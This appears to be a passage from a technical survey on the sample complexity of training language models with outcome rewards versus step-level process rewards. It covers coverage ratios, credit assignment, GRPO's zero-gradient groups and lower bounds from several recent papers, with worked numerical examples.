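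$$r_1=\frac{1-x}{4},\qquad r_2=\frac{1+x}{4}+\max\bigl(0,\,x-\tfrac12\bigr),\qquad r_1+r_2=\frac12+\max\bigl(0,\,x-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

Each reward changes whenever $x$ changes, so either one alone gives the learner information about $\theta$. Since $r_1$ is linear in $a$, exact step labels from $d$ independent directions are enough to calculate $\theta$. When the rewards are added, the falling part of $r_1$ cancels the rising part of $r_2$, so the outcome label is ½ for every direction more than 60 degrees away from $\theta$, although the best direction has a label of 1. In 100 dimensions, only about one direction in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of $\theta$, and each further dimension reduces that share by about 13%. A learner with outcome labels needs about 10 million attempts for an even chance of seeing any label other than ½, whereas a learner with exact step labels needs only 100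 to calculate $\theta$.

In the earlier proofs, errors cancel under a particular behaviour policy. Here the true rewards cancel for almost every action the learner could try, so varied data do not solve the problem.

The example doesn't contradict the polynomial bounds that Cassel and colleagues obtained for rewards that are linear in $d$ features. A sum of linear functions is linear, so the total remains easy to learn. But the sum of two generalized linear functions can be hard to learn even when each function is easy to learn.

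The example does not contradict the polynomial guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove for problems with bounded coverability, because its coverability is exponential in $d$. Every possible $\theta$ has its own best direction, and any list of directions that contains a nearly best one for each $\theta$ must be exponentially long in $d$, so no single distribution can cover them all well. Algorithms with step labels can still succeed because they generalize to directions they have never tried. Their guarantees depend on the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs whose values the learner can't yet predict from the earlier ones. This dimension is about $d$ for a linear function of $d$ features but exponential in $d$ for the total in the example, so a guarantee based on the eluder dimension of the step rewards does not carry over to outcome labels.

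### How the effect of an early step fades

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) derives another exponential bound, for the narrower task of deciding from outcomes whether a particular step was right. The bound covers factory lines as well as chains of reasoning. In the model, an attempt passes through a series of abstract states. On a factory line these could be "within specification" and "defective", and in a chain of reasoning a state could be the mathematical content of a partial solution, regardless of its wording. The next state depends only on the current one, and the last state determines success or failure.

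The main assumption is that every step blurs the past. Emadi measures the difference between two distributions over abstract states by the $\chi^2$-divergence,

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z\frac{(P(z)-Q(z))^2}{Q(z)},$$

and assumes that each step multiplies it by at most a constant $\eta<1$. This holds whenever any two abstract states have some successors in common. Now take two hypotheses about step $t$, for example that it was sound or that it introduced a defect, and let $\Delta^2$ be the divergence between the states they produce. By the end of the attempt at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ remains. A test whose two error probabilities add up to at most $\varepsilon$ therefore needs

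$$n\;\ge\;\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes, as long as the denominator is at most 1. Solving for $H-t$ gives the critical horizon, the distance beyond which $n$ outcomes are too few to judge a step:

$$H_{crit}=\frac{\ln\bigl(n\Delta^2/(1-\varepsilon)^2\bigr)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

For a million outcomes and $\Delta^2=0.1$, it is about 110 steps if $\eta=0.9$ and 32 steps if $\eta=0.7$.

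A chain with two states shows the effect. An attempt is either on track or off track, switches between the two with probability 5% at each step, and succeeds if it ends on track. This gives $\eta=(1-2\times0.05)^2=0.81$. If action A at the start puts the attempt on track, action B puts it off track, and fifty more steps follow, the success rates are 50.26% after A and 49.74% after B. It takes about 150,000 attempts for this gap to be twice its standard error.

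This learner, however, compares only success rates. Emadi's definition of outcome supervision lets the learner see every state, but the theorem covers only tests that use the outcome labels. A learner that can tell on-track states from off-track ones needs far fewer attempts, because it soon finds that A leads to the on-track state, that states rarely switch, and that attempts ending on track succeed. The difference is even larger in the additive ten-step chain. Under the coin-flipper, the labels have the same distribution whichever actions are good, so labels alone could never identify the good actions, but eleven labeled trajectories are usually enough. Emadi's bound is relevant when the learner cannot recognize the abstract states, as when it can read every line of a proof but cannot tell which lines are valid.

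A step that is hard to judge may also matter very little. In the on-track example, choosing B lowers the probability of success by half a percentage point. More generally, the contraction that makes a step hard to judge also limits its effect on the probability of success to $\tfrac12\eta^{(H-t)/2}\Delta$. Needing exponentially many outcomes to detect an exponentially small loss does not make it hard to find a good policy.

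This reassurance fails for the product chain. When the coin-flipper chooses the later actions, getting the first action right raises the chance of success by only 1/512, because a later action will probably be wrong. Once the later actions are all right, the first action alone determines whether the attempt succeeds. How much a step matters therefore depends on the policy that completes the attempt. Emadi's bound holds that policy fixed, so proving that the best policy is exponentially hard to find requires Ren and Xie's theorem.

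The assumptions do not imply that coverage ratios grow exponentially in deep processes, which is Emadi's reason for saying that Jia and colleagues' theorem does not cover the result. If the behaviour policy chooses between A and B by a coin flip, the on-track example has $C_{sa}=2$ at any length. Jia and colleagues' theorem then bounds the error in a policy's value with polynomially many trajectories, while the test based on outcomes alone still needs exponentially many.

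Emadi also considers running many continuations from the same point and comparing how often they succeed. If the outcomes of $W$ continuations have pairwise correlation $\rho$, they carry as much information as $W/(1+(W-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which is never more than $1/\rho$. At $\rho=0.2$, 500 continuations count as about five. But continuations sampled independently from a fixed starting point are uncorrelated, so the estimate for that point keeps improving as $W$ grows. The limit then applies to an average over many starting points. The signal still fades with distance, so judging distant steps still takes many continuations.

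### What labels at intervals restore

A checkpoint is a label on the abstract state partway through an attempt. It replaces the distance to the end, $H-t$, with the distance to the next checkpoint. If every step loses information at the same rate, even spacing is best, and the longest gap with $m$ checkpoints is $H/(m+1)$ steps, rounded up. The table applies Emadi's bound to the hardest step of a 100-step process with $\eta=0.8$, $\Delta^2=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

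| Checkpoints before the final outcome | Longest gap | Attempts needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 billion |
| 1 | 50 | 570,000 |
| 3 | 25 | 2,100 |
| 9 | 10 | 75 |

For a process of a given length, a few checkpoints eliminate most of the samples needed. But to keep the number of samples polynomial as processes get longer, the number of checkpoints must grow at least in proportion to $H/\log H$, which is nearly one for every fixed number of steps. Emadi shows that when some steps lose more information than others, a greedy rule uses the fewest checkpoints. It places each checkpoint as far along as the available sample allows, so checkpoints are closer together where information disappears fastest.

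In the product chain, the benefit also depends on which steps the checkpoint covers. Suppose an inspector reports after step 5 and again after step 10. If each report covers only the latest five steps, the coin-flipper gets each half right once in 32 trajectories, so a few hundred trajectories almost certainly reveal both halves. If the second report covers all ten steps, it gives information about the second half only when the first half was right, and the coin-flipper still gets all ten steps right once in 1,024 trajectories. A learner that explores avoids this problem because it can find the first half, repeat it, and then search for the second, with at most 64 attempts in total.

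Step labels can also mislead a developer who just adds them up. Suppose any mistake makes an attempt fail, and one policy makes one mistake in every 100-step attempt, while another makes none in half of its attempts and ten in the rest. The first policy averages 99 correct steps against the second's 95, but it never succeeds, while the second succeeds half the time. Emadi found a milder conflict in 50 language-model solutions to school mathematics problems, eight of which had at least 80% of their steps right but gave a wrong answer.

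Maximizing the product directly is also difficult, because its slope can be very small. If each of $H$ steps is right with probability $p$, the slope of the product $p^H$ is $p^{H-1}$ times the slope of the sum $Hp$. For $p=0.95$ and $H=100$, that ratio is about 0.006. Emadi proposes training on the sum first and shifting weight to the product as $p$ rises.

### Measuring what aggregation loses

Sums and products are two of many ways to combine step rewards into an outcome. Ren and Xie describe how much a given rule hides with two coefficients. The reward process coefficient compares differences between candidate step rewards with the differences they make to outcomes:

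$$\kappa=\sup_{r\ne r'}\frac{\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi_b}\bigl[(r_h-r'_h)^2\bigr]}{\mathbb E_{\pi_b}\bigl[(R(\tau;r)-R(\tau;r'))^2\bigr]},$$

where $R(\tau;r)$ is the outcome that the rule assigns to trajectory $\tau$ if the step rewards are $r$. A large $\kappa$ means that two very different sets of step rewards can produce nearly the same labels.

In the additive ten-step chain, when two candidates disagree about the good action at $k$ steps, the numerator and denominator of $\kappa$ are both $0.01k$, so $\kappa=1$. In the product chain the numerator is $k$, but the candidates' outcomes differ only on the two trajectories that are perfect under one candidate or the other. The denominator is therefore 2/1,024, and $\kappa$ reaches 5,120 when the candidates disagree at all ten steps. For a product chain of $H$ steps, $\kappa$ is at least $H\,2^{H-1}$.

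The Bellman inverse coefficient, $\chi$, measures a loss in planning. It has the same numerator as $\kappa$, and its denominator sums the squared differences between the target values that dynamic programming computes at each step. When rewards are added, changing one changes the target equally, so $\chi=1$. When rewards are multiplied, the target is the reward times the chance that all later steps succeed. If a policy chooses the remaining nine actions by coin flip, a difference of 1 in the first reward becomes 1/512 in the target, or 1/262,144 when squared. If the remaining steps cannot succeed, the difference becomes zero and $\chi$ is infinite.

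Ren and Xie extend OPAC, their pessimistic actor-critic method, to other rules and bound the shortfall by

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}^2L\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa H^2C_{sa}(\pi^\star)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\chi H^4}{n}}\right),$$

leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible outcome. The rule must work step by step, multiplying the value of what follows by a factor between 0 and 1 and adding a term. Both may depend on the current reward, and $L$ limits how fast they change with it. The learner must also know the rule. Under these conditions outcome labels suffice with polynomially many trajectories whenever $\kappa$ and $\chi$ are polynomial.

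A product can satisfy this if mistakes are not fatal. Suppose a bad action in the ten-step chain multiplies the chance of success by 0.9 instead of 0. Then $\kappa$ is about 2.5. It rises to about 25,000 for a hundred steps, but falls to 2.7 if each bad action multiplies the chance by 0.99. An ordinary trajectory must keep a reasonable chance of success, so that a single mistake still makes a visible difference.

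A large coefficient does not prove that a problem is hard. Even when the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, $\kappa$ is infinite if the candidates include shifts of reward from one step to another, because such shifts leave every sum unchanged. Ren and Xie need a separate argument to recover the bound that $\kappa=1$ would give. They also consider outcomes equal to the largest step reward, where the last step always yields 1 and every earlier step yields less. All labels are then 1, so the earlier rewards cannot be recovered and $\kappa$ is infinite. But every policy that stays within the recorded states and actions also earns 1, so knowing the earlier rewards would not help the learner.

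## Whether language-model reasoning meets the conditions of the proofs

A language model writes its solution to a mathematics problem one token at a time. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token to it, so the transitions are deterministic and known. The horizon is the number of tokens, and the outcome label often comes from a program that compares the final answer with the correct one.

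This choice of state makes every policy memoryless, because the state contains everything the model could remember. The independence condition in Jia and colleagues' proof therefore holds automatically, but coverage gets worse.

### Coverage when the state is the whole text

Two solutions that differ in one early word never return to a common state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C_{sa}$ then rises to $C_{traj}$, so their theorem loses its advantage over reweighting whole trajectories. General guarantees for step labels also depend on $C_{sa}$, so when $C_{traj}$ is huge, the theorem equates two useless guarantees.

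Suppose a solution must follow one particular path of 1,000 steps, and the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) takes the needed step with probability 0.99 each time. The ratio at a single step is only 1.01, but over the whole path it is

$$C_{sa}=C_{traj}=0.99^{-1000}\approx 23{,}000.$$

The base model follows the path about once in 23,000 attempts.

Few problems demand one exact text, though. Let $p$ be the base model's chance of a right answer. Sampling from the base model and keeping only the right answers is itself a policy, one that always succeeds and makes every correct text $1/p$ times as likely as before. Its coverage ratio is therefore $1/p$, however long the solutions are. No policy that always succeeds can have a smaller ratio, even with a different definition of the state, because non-negative step rewards satisfy

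$$J(\pi)=\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi}[r_h]\;\le\;C_{sa}(\pi)\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[r_h]=C_{sa}(\pi)\,J(\pi_b).$$

With success-or-failure labels, the coverage ratio is the inverse of the base model's success rate. A problem that the model solves once in twenty attempts has a ratio of 20, even if the solutions run to thousands of tokens. If the model never solves a problem, the ratio is infinite.

### States that forget part of the text

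A state that leaves out irrelevant history can lower $C_{sa}$ when the label is graded. For example, suppose a program has ten independent functions, the label is the share that pass their tests, and the base model writes each function correctly half the time. If writing one function counts as one action and the state is the whole text, $C_{sa}$ is at least 1,024 for a policy that gets all ten right. If the state records only which function comes next, $C_{sa}$ can be as low as 2, but no lower, because the base model's average label is half that policy's.

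The shorter state must still meet the other conditions. Whether function seven passes its tests must not depend on text the state leaves out, so no function can call an earlier one. The base model's output must not depend on that text either. If the model misreads the specification when writing the first function, it may repeat the mistake in the other nine, and the ten results are then no longer independent given the state. Keeping the whole text in the state guarantees independence but reduces coverage.

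*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) applies the idea to language models and reports that such states could overcome a plateau in performance. It leaves complex real-world tasks to future work.

Coverage can also improve without any change to the state. Ren and Xie's theorems use the plain ratio between two policies, but they point out that this ratio could be tested only against functions in the learner's candidate set. Data on one text would then count as data on another if no candidate function distinguishes the two texts.

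### What a strong base model contributes

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the number of labels a learner needs from the number of responses it must sample. They first treat a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action. This costs nothing in coverage, since $C_{sa}$ has already reached $C_{traj}$. The learner chooses among policies of the form

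$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is the base model, $\phi$ gives $d$ features of the response, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the base model. The goal is the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty.

An existing algorithm needs only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, whatever the base model's coverage. But Foster and colleagues prove that a learner must draw roughly

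$$\min\bigl\{C_{traj},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\bigr\}$$

samples in the worst case, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, unless it asks for labels on a fixed share of all possible responses. Their hard case contains one good response that the base model rarely writes. The learner can sample until that response appears or search for the right $\theta$, and the search takes exponentially many tries in $d$.

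With $\beta=0.1$ and rewards of at most 1, the second term in the minimum caps the requirement at about 22,000 samples. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the cap is low only when the target policy, the best policy under the penalty, improves little on the base model. If the base model succeeds once in a billion attempts, the target policy still succeeds only about once in 45,000.

The SpannerSampling algorithm matches the lower bound up to polynomial factors. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests labels only for pairs that differ in a direction of feature space that earlier labelled pairs have not covered. It then estimates $\theta$ and samples from an improved policy by drawing responses from the base model and rejecting most of them. Poor coverage therefore increases the amount of computation, while the number of labels stays polynomial in $d$ and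 $1/\beta$. This helps when people supply the labels, but much less when a program can check answers with very little computation and most of the computation goes into generating text.

Foster and colleagues also show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, an algorithm that explores only with policies of the form $\pi_\theta$, without the filtering at sampling time, cannot be efficient in both labels and computing time. This holds even if the algorithm may use time polynomial in $e^{1/\beta}$.

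Exploring from partial solutions can do far better, because the relevant ratio is then the largest one for a single token given the text before it. In the thousand-step example, this ratio is 1.01, while $C_{traj}$ is 23,000. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that returns to informative prefixes and fits a policy from the last token back to the first. It needs polynomially many labels and a number of samples polynomial in the single-token ratio. Actions can also be longer pieces of text, such as a lemma in a proof.

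This result is consistent with the all-success chain, where the single-step ratio is 2 but outcome labels require exponentially many trajectories. The algorithm assumes that the best policy under the penalty can be written token by token using known features, which in effect makes the value of each partial solution linear in those features. To meet this assumption on the all-success chain, the features would have to separate correct prefixes from incorrect ones for every possible answer, which would take exponentially many features. The assumption can fail even when rewards are linear in the features and add up over tokens. Foster and colleagues regard the theorem as a proof of concept, and it is an open question whether a real model's features come close to meeting the assumption.

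The coverage itself has to come from earlier training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study when a model acquires it by learning to predict the next token of existing text. They replace the worst-case ratio with a probability,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

which is the share of responses from $\pi$ that the trained model $\hat\pi$ writes at least $N$ times too rarely. A few responses that $\hat\pi$ never writes make $C_{traj}$ infinite but barely change this share. The share also determines how well best-of-$N$ sampling works, where a developer draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Using a number of samples proportional to $N$, its worst-case shortfall from $\pi$ is of the order of $\mathrm{Cov}_N$.

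The usual measure of prediction quality suggests that long texts are hopeless. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model adds up over tokens, and a bound based on it calls for exponentially many samples in that total. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that coverage can be much better than this. For models with fixed features of size at most $B$, trained on $n$ texts, the expected value of $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most of order

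$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\star^2}{n\log N}}+\frac{B^2}{n}.$$

The length of the text does not appear explicitly. The quantity $\sigma_\star^2$ measures how much each token's features vary given the preceding text, summed over all tokens. In effect, it is a count of the pivotal tokens, where the text could continue in several ways. In the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the final divergence grew in proportion to length, while $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ showed no dependence on length.

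In the thousand-step calculation, the chance of success depends more on the number of pivotal tokens, where the choice is uncertain, than on the length of the text. If 980 steps are practically certain and only 20 are real choices, a probability of 0.99 of choosing correctly at each of the 20 gives an 82% chance of following the whole path. A probability of 0.8 still gives an average of one success in 87 attempts.

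These results assume that the training text already contains good solutions with some minimum probability, and that the set of candidate models includes the true distribution of that text. They explain how a model can gain coverage from its data, so they offer little assurance about problems whose solutions are unlike anything in the data. The proof that coverage is necessary applies to best-of-$N$ sampling, and Chen, Huang and colleagues describe the role of coverage in reinforcement learning as less well understood.

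### Neither a sum nor a product of step marks

The sufficiency proofs also require the outcome to be a sum of step rewards. If the state is the whole text, the reward from a program that checks only the final answer trivially meets this requirement, because the entire reward can be assigned to the last token. However, defining the state this way leads to poor coverage.

Ren and Xie put mathematics with step-by-step checking in a different category. They say that reward models for mathematical reasoning effectively multiply the scores of individual steps, so the outcome is a success only if every step succeeds, and the exponential lower bound for all-success outcomes applies.

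Multiplication is a poor description of many answer-checked tasks, since one wrong step need not ruin a solution. A model may notice a mistake and go back, and Jia and colleagues mention solutions that contain a mistake in the middle but still reach the correct answer. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of its steps and, once off track, has a 9% chance of recovering at each later step. In the long run it is on track

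$$\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.01}=90\%$$

of the time, so a thousand-step solution ends correctly nine times in ten. Without recovery, it would do so once in 23,000 attempts. These rates are invented, but they show that the exponential cost depends on errors being permanent.

Recovery from errors also breaks the assumption that a fixed rule combines the marks into the outcome. Two solutions can both have the marks right, wrong, right, but the third step corrects the error in one, which ends with a correct answer, and leaves it uncorrected in the other, which ends with an incorrect one. The outcome is therefore not the sum, the product or any other function of these marks, so Ren and Xie's guarantee for other known rules doesn't apply to them either.

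Formal proofs fit the product better, because a proof checker rejects any proof that contains an invalid line. But the product describes only the submitted proof, and a model that revises its drafts before submitting can make many errors and still succeed.

### Candidate rewards for proofs and programs

Realizability is the assumption that the true reward function is among the learner's candidates. When a program checks the answers, the developer already has the reward function for the training problems but doesn't know which texts will pass. The assumption matters more when a learned model must score solutions without an answer key.

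For formal proofs, a suitable set of candidates exists in principle, because a proof checker is a computer program. The number of programs of up to a million bits has a natural logarithm of about 693,000, which is small enough to use in a polynomial bound, but no computer could search them all for the one that best fits the data. Developers train neural networks instead, and the theorems do not establish that a given network can represent an accurate checker. Judging ordinary software is harder still, because no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether it will behave correctly on every permitted input.

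Several of the algorithms with proven guarantees also need a set of candidate value functions. For an unfinished mathematical proof, the best attainable value is 1 if some continuation within the length limit completes it and 0 otherwise. A network that computed this value exactly could write a proof whenever one exists within the limit, by choosing at each step a token that keeps the value at 1. Assuming that the candidate set contains this function is therefore close to assuming that it contains a perfect theorem prover.

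An approximate value function may be good enough, but the guarantees tolerate little error. Ren and Xie's bound on the shortfall includes a term

$$\sqrt{H\,C_{sa}(\pi^\star)\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}\,,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is the mean squared amount by which the best candidate value function is inconsistent from one step to the next. With $H=1{,}000$ and $C_{sa}=23{,}000$, this multiplies the typical error $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}$ by about 4,800. Keeping the term below one percentage point of success requires a typical error of about two millionths, ignoring constants and logarithms. Since this is an upper bound, a learner may do well with larger errors, but the theorem would not explain why.

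### Valid steps and steps that help

The theorems assume that one reward function produces both the outcome labels and the per-step labels, but people who mark the steps of a solution often judge whether each step is valid instead of scoring it by that function.

Consider a problem about 12 boxes of 8 pencils, from which a shop gives away 6 pencils. The correct calculation is $96-6=90$. A model writes $12\times8=86$ and then $86-6=90$, so its two errors cancel and the answer is right. One way to define a step's share of the outcome is the change it makes in the chance of a right answer. Suppose the model starts with an 80% chance and would seldom recover from the first error:

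| Line | Valid? | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Share of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12\times8=86$ | No | 5% | $-75$ points |
| $86-6=90$ | No | 100% | $+95$ points |

The second line receives a large positive share even though it is false. A valid line, such as the remark that 12 is even, can have a share of zero. A valid line can also have a negative share, for example if it commits the model to a correct but laborious method that the model often gets wrong. Unlike its validity, a step's share depends on how the model is likely to continue.

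Outcome labels cannot reveal a standard of validity that does not affect the outcome. On this problem, a policy that always writes the false pair of lines earns the same label as one that always writes the correct calculation. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm would separate them. This gap matters because a developer who cares about validity would rank the two policies differently, whereas a shift of reward from one step to another is also invisible in the labels but harmless.

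Other problems can supply some of the missing information. A model that consistently computes $12\times8$ as 86 will fail when the product itself is the answer, so outcome labels on varied problems discourage false arithmetic. They don't discourage errors that never affect an answer, such as an unjustified claim that happens to be true. Experiments are needed to measure how often models reach right answers by flawed reasoning.

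One label for a whole solution could measure validity if a judge accepted the solution only when every line was valid, as a formal proof checker does. This outcome label would measure what the developer actually wants, but it would also be an all-success outcome, to which the exponential lower bound can apply.

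## Analyses of policy-gradient training from outcomes

The sufficiency proofs use algorithms that search through whole sets of reward and value functions, and nobody knows how to run such a search efficiently on neural networks. Developers instead train language models with policy gradients, which sample attempts, score them, and make the text of high-scoring attempts more likely, without working out how much each step contributed to the score. This cruder procedure may fail to extract enough information from the outcome labels, even if they contain it.

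### The same credit for every token

Let $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ be a response to a prompt $x$, $R$ its outcome label and $\pi_\theta$ a model with parameters $\theta$. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, changes the parameters in the direction

$$g=(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Each term of the sum is the direction that raises the probability of one token fastest. The factor $R-b$ is the advantage of the response, and the baseline $b$ is usually an estimate of the average reward on the same prompt. Subtracting it leaves the average of $g$ unchanged. *ResT*, a 2025 paper on tool-using models, gives the short proof in *ResT* (2025)'s appendix: the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so

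$$\sum_{y_t}\pi_\theta(y_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)=\nabla_\theta\sum_{y_t}\pi_\theta(y_t)=\nabla_\theta 1=0 .$$

A good baseline does reduce the variance. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) obtains one by sampling a group of $G$ attempts at the same prompt and computing

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

The advantage $A_i$ then replaces $R-b$. GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model, but this limit has no effect while the attempts come from the current model. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) points out that every token of a response receives the same advantage, as if writing the whole response were a single action. According to *ARCA* (2026), the setting most relevant to recent reasoning models combines sparse outcome rewards with fresh samples and no learned value function.

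In the additive ten-step chain, training on an above-average trajectory therefore makes its bad actions more likely too, and training on a below-average one makes its good actions less likely. Good actions appear more often in better trajectories, so these mistakes average out, but this takes time.

To see how long, give each step its own parameter $\theta_t$ and let $1/(1+e^{-\theta_t})$ be the probability of the good action, starting at ½. The gradient of the log-probability is then $+\tfrac12$ for the good action and $-\tfrac12$ for the bad one. If there are $H$ steps and each good action earns $1/H$, the estimate for one step from one trajectory has

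$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{4H},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{\sqrt{H-1}}{4H}.$$

The noise is three times the signal at ten steps and ten times at a hundred, all of it from chance variation at the other steps. Averaging over $n$ trajectories divides the noise by $\sqrt n$, so it falls to the size of the signal after $H-1$ trajectories. With step labels and a baseline for each step, the estimate has no noise and always equals $1/(4H)$.

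On this chain, spreading the credit evenly multiplies the number of trajectories needed by about $H$, which is a polynomial increase. This is still wasteful, because least squares over the possible answers usually identifies every good action after eleven trajectories, whereas after nine trajectories the policy gradient for a single step is only as large as its noise.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

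Success-or-failure labels add another difficulty, because successes may be rare. Write $S$ for the sum over tokens in the formula for $g$, and $p$ for the success rate on the prompt. The average of $S$ over all responses is zero, for the same reason that a baseline does no harm. With $b=p$ and $p$ small,

$$\mathbb E[g]=p\;\mathbb E[S\mid\text{success}],\qquad \mathbb E\,\|g\|^2\approx p\;\mathbb E\bigl[\|S\|^2\mid\text{success}\bigr].$$

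As the success rate $p$ falls, the signal shrinks in proportion to $p$, but the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt p$. With $n$ attempts, the squared signal-to-noise ratio grows like $np$, so a success rate a hundred times lower requires a hundred times as many attempts to keep the same ratio. Noise also tends to grow with response length, even if only a few tokens affect the result, because the contributions of different tokens to $S$ are uncorrelated and the mean square of $S$ is therefore a sum over tokens. *Think, then Score* (2026) cites measurements in which gradient variance rose with response length.

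In GRPO the rarity of success shows up as groups without any gradient. If all sixteen attempts fail, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all sixteen succeed. The chance of a mixed group is $1-(1-p)^{16}-p^{16}$:

| Success rate on the prompt | Groups of 16 without a success | Groups with a gradient | Attempts per group with a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
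| 50% | 0.0015% | 99.997% | 16 |
| 1% | 85.1% | 14.9% | 108 |
| 0.01% | 99.84% | 0.16% | about 10,000 |

The mixed groups also differ in quality. At 50%, a typical group has eight successes with an advantage of $+1$ and eight failures with $-1$. At the two lower rates, a mixed group usually contains one success, with an advantage of $+3.9$, and fifteen failures with $-0.26$ each. The update then pushes the model strongly towards one text, including every accidental choice of words in it. A baseline from outside the group would not help much. If the baseline were a known success rate of 0.01%, each failure would get an advantage of $-0.0001$ and push the model slightly away from one of the countless texts that fail.

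These rates apply to single prompts, and an average over a dataset can hide large differences between them. An average of 1% may mean that the model solves 2% of the problems half the time and never solves the rest. GRPO then gets strong gradients from that 2% and none from the other problems.

### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, turn this arithmetic into theorems about a simplified language model. It writes responses of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$, with next-token probabilities

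$$p_w(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\;\propto\;\exp\bigl(w\cdot\phi(x,y_{<i},y_i)\bigr).$$

The features $\phi$ are fixed, and training changes only the weights $w$. Every prompt has exactly one correct response. A margin condition requires that some weight vector of length 1 score each correct next token at least $\gamma$ higher than any alternative when all earlier tokens are correct. The outcome reward is 1 if the whole response is correct and 0 otherwise.

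Their version of REINFORCE has no baseline, so a failure changes nothing and a success works like an ordinary supervised example. The expensive part is finding successes. For each prompt the learner first tries its current model. If that fails, it draws from a mixture of the base model and blind guessing until an attempt passes or it reaches a limit. Over the whole run the current model fails about $1/\gamma^2$ times, and each failure costs about $1/\alpha$ further attempts if the base model writes the correct response with probability $\alpha$. Bringing the average error down to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about

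$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

checks of the reward, ignoring logarithms.

Since $\alpha$ varies from prompt to prompt, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define a likelihood quantile $\alpha(\varepsilon)$ such that all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the prompts have a base success rate of at least $\alpha(\varepsilon)$. The first term in the bracket then becomes the smaller of $1/\alpha(\varepsilon)$ and $k^H$, the expected number of tries needed by blind guessing.

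Suppose the base model solves 90% of the prompts at least once in twenty attempts and has practically no chance of solving the rest. The learner can reach an error of 15% without solving any of the hard prompts, so the first term is 20. To reach 5%, it must solve at least half of them, and the term rises to $k^H$, which is about $10^{193}$ for $k = 32$ tokens and $H = 128$ positions.

Process rewards remove this jump. In the theorem, a process reward is a check, after any token, of whether the response so far is correct. The learner can then find the right token at one position before it moves to the next. The number of checks falls to about

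$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(H\min\Bigl\{\frac{1}{\alpha_{tok}(\varepsilon)},\,k\Bigr\}+\frac1\varepsilon\right),$$

where $\alpha_{tok}$ is the same quantile for the least likely token of the correct response, given a correct beginning. In the example, $k^H\approx10^{193}$ becomes $Hk=4{,}096$.

Process rewards help most when the base model is fairly good at every step but almost never gets all of them right. If a response has 100 uncertain tokens and the model chooses each correctly 80% of the time, it gets the whole response right about once in five billion attempts. A learner that can check each token needs to sample only about 125 tokens to get them all right. If the base model already succeeds once in ten attempts, process rewards add little, because learning from outcome rewards also takes few attempts.

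Lower bounds show that for some problems and base models, every algorithm, not just policy gradient, needs about $1/(\gamma^2\alpha(\varepsilon))$ checks of the outcome. In the worst case, supervised training of the base model needs about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples to raise $\alpha(\varepsilon)$ above $k^{-H}$, and with slightly more it reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ on its own. Outcome rewards in such problems therefore either require a prohibitive number of checks or are hardly needed. Outside the worst case they can help more. For example, a base model that solves every prompt once in twenty attempts has an error of 95%, and outcome rewards can remove most of it with few checks.

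Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu contrast their bound with the theorem of Jia and colleagues. They call the obstacle computational rather than statistical, because a learner would have to query a learned reward model just as often. But their bound also counts queries to the true reward, so it limits what a learner can learn from outcome labels. The two results are compatible because Jia and colleagues' bound grows with the coverage ratio, which is $1/\alpha$ here.

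The results of a synthetic experiment matched the theory's predictions. The task had 128 tokens per response, a vocabulary of 32 and prompts scattered around 32 centres. After supervised training, the model's success rate was below $10^{-12}$ at four of the centres. After 4,000 policy-gradient steps with outcome rewards, each on 1,024 prompts, the success rates at all four were still near zero and the test error had stopped falling. With process rewards, the average success rate at the four centres rose and the test error kept falling.

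The evidence from real models is weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu sampled 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B-Base and from Qwen3-8B, the version with further training. The trained version did better across most of the difficulty range, but neither model produced a correct answer to the hardest problems. Sixty-four failures are compatible with a success rate of 4%, so this result does not show that the base model could not solve those problems. The experiment also compares two finished models, so it does not isolate the effect of outcome rewards.

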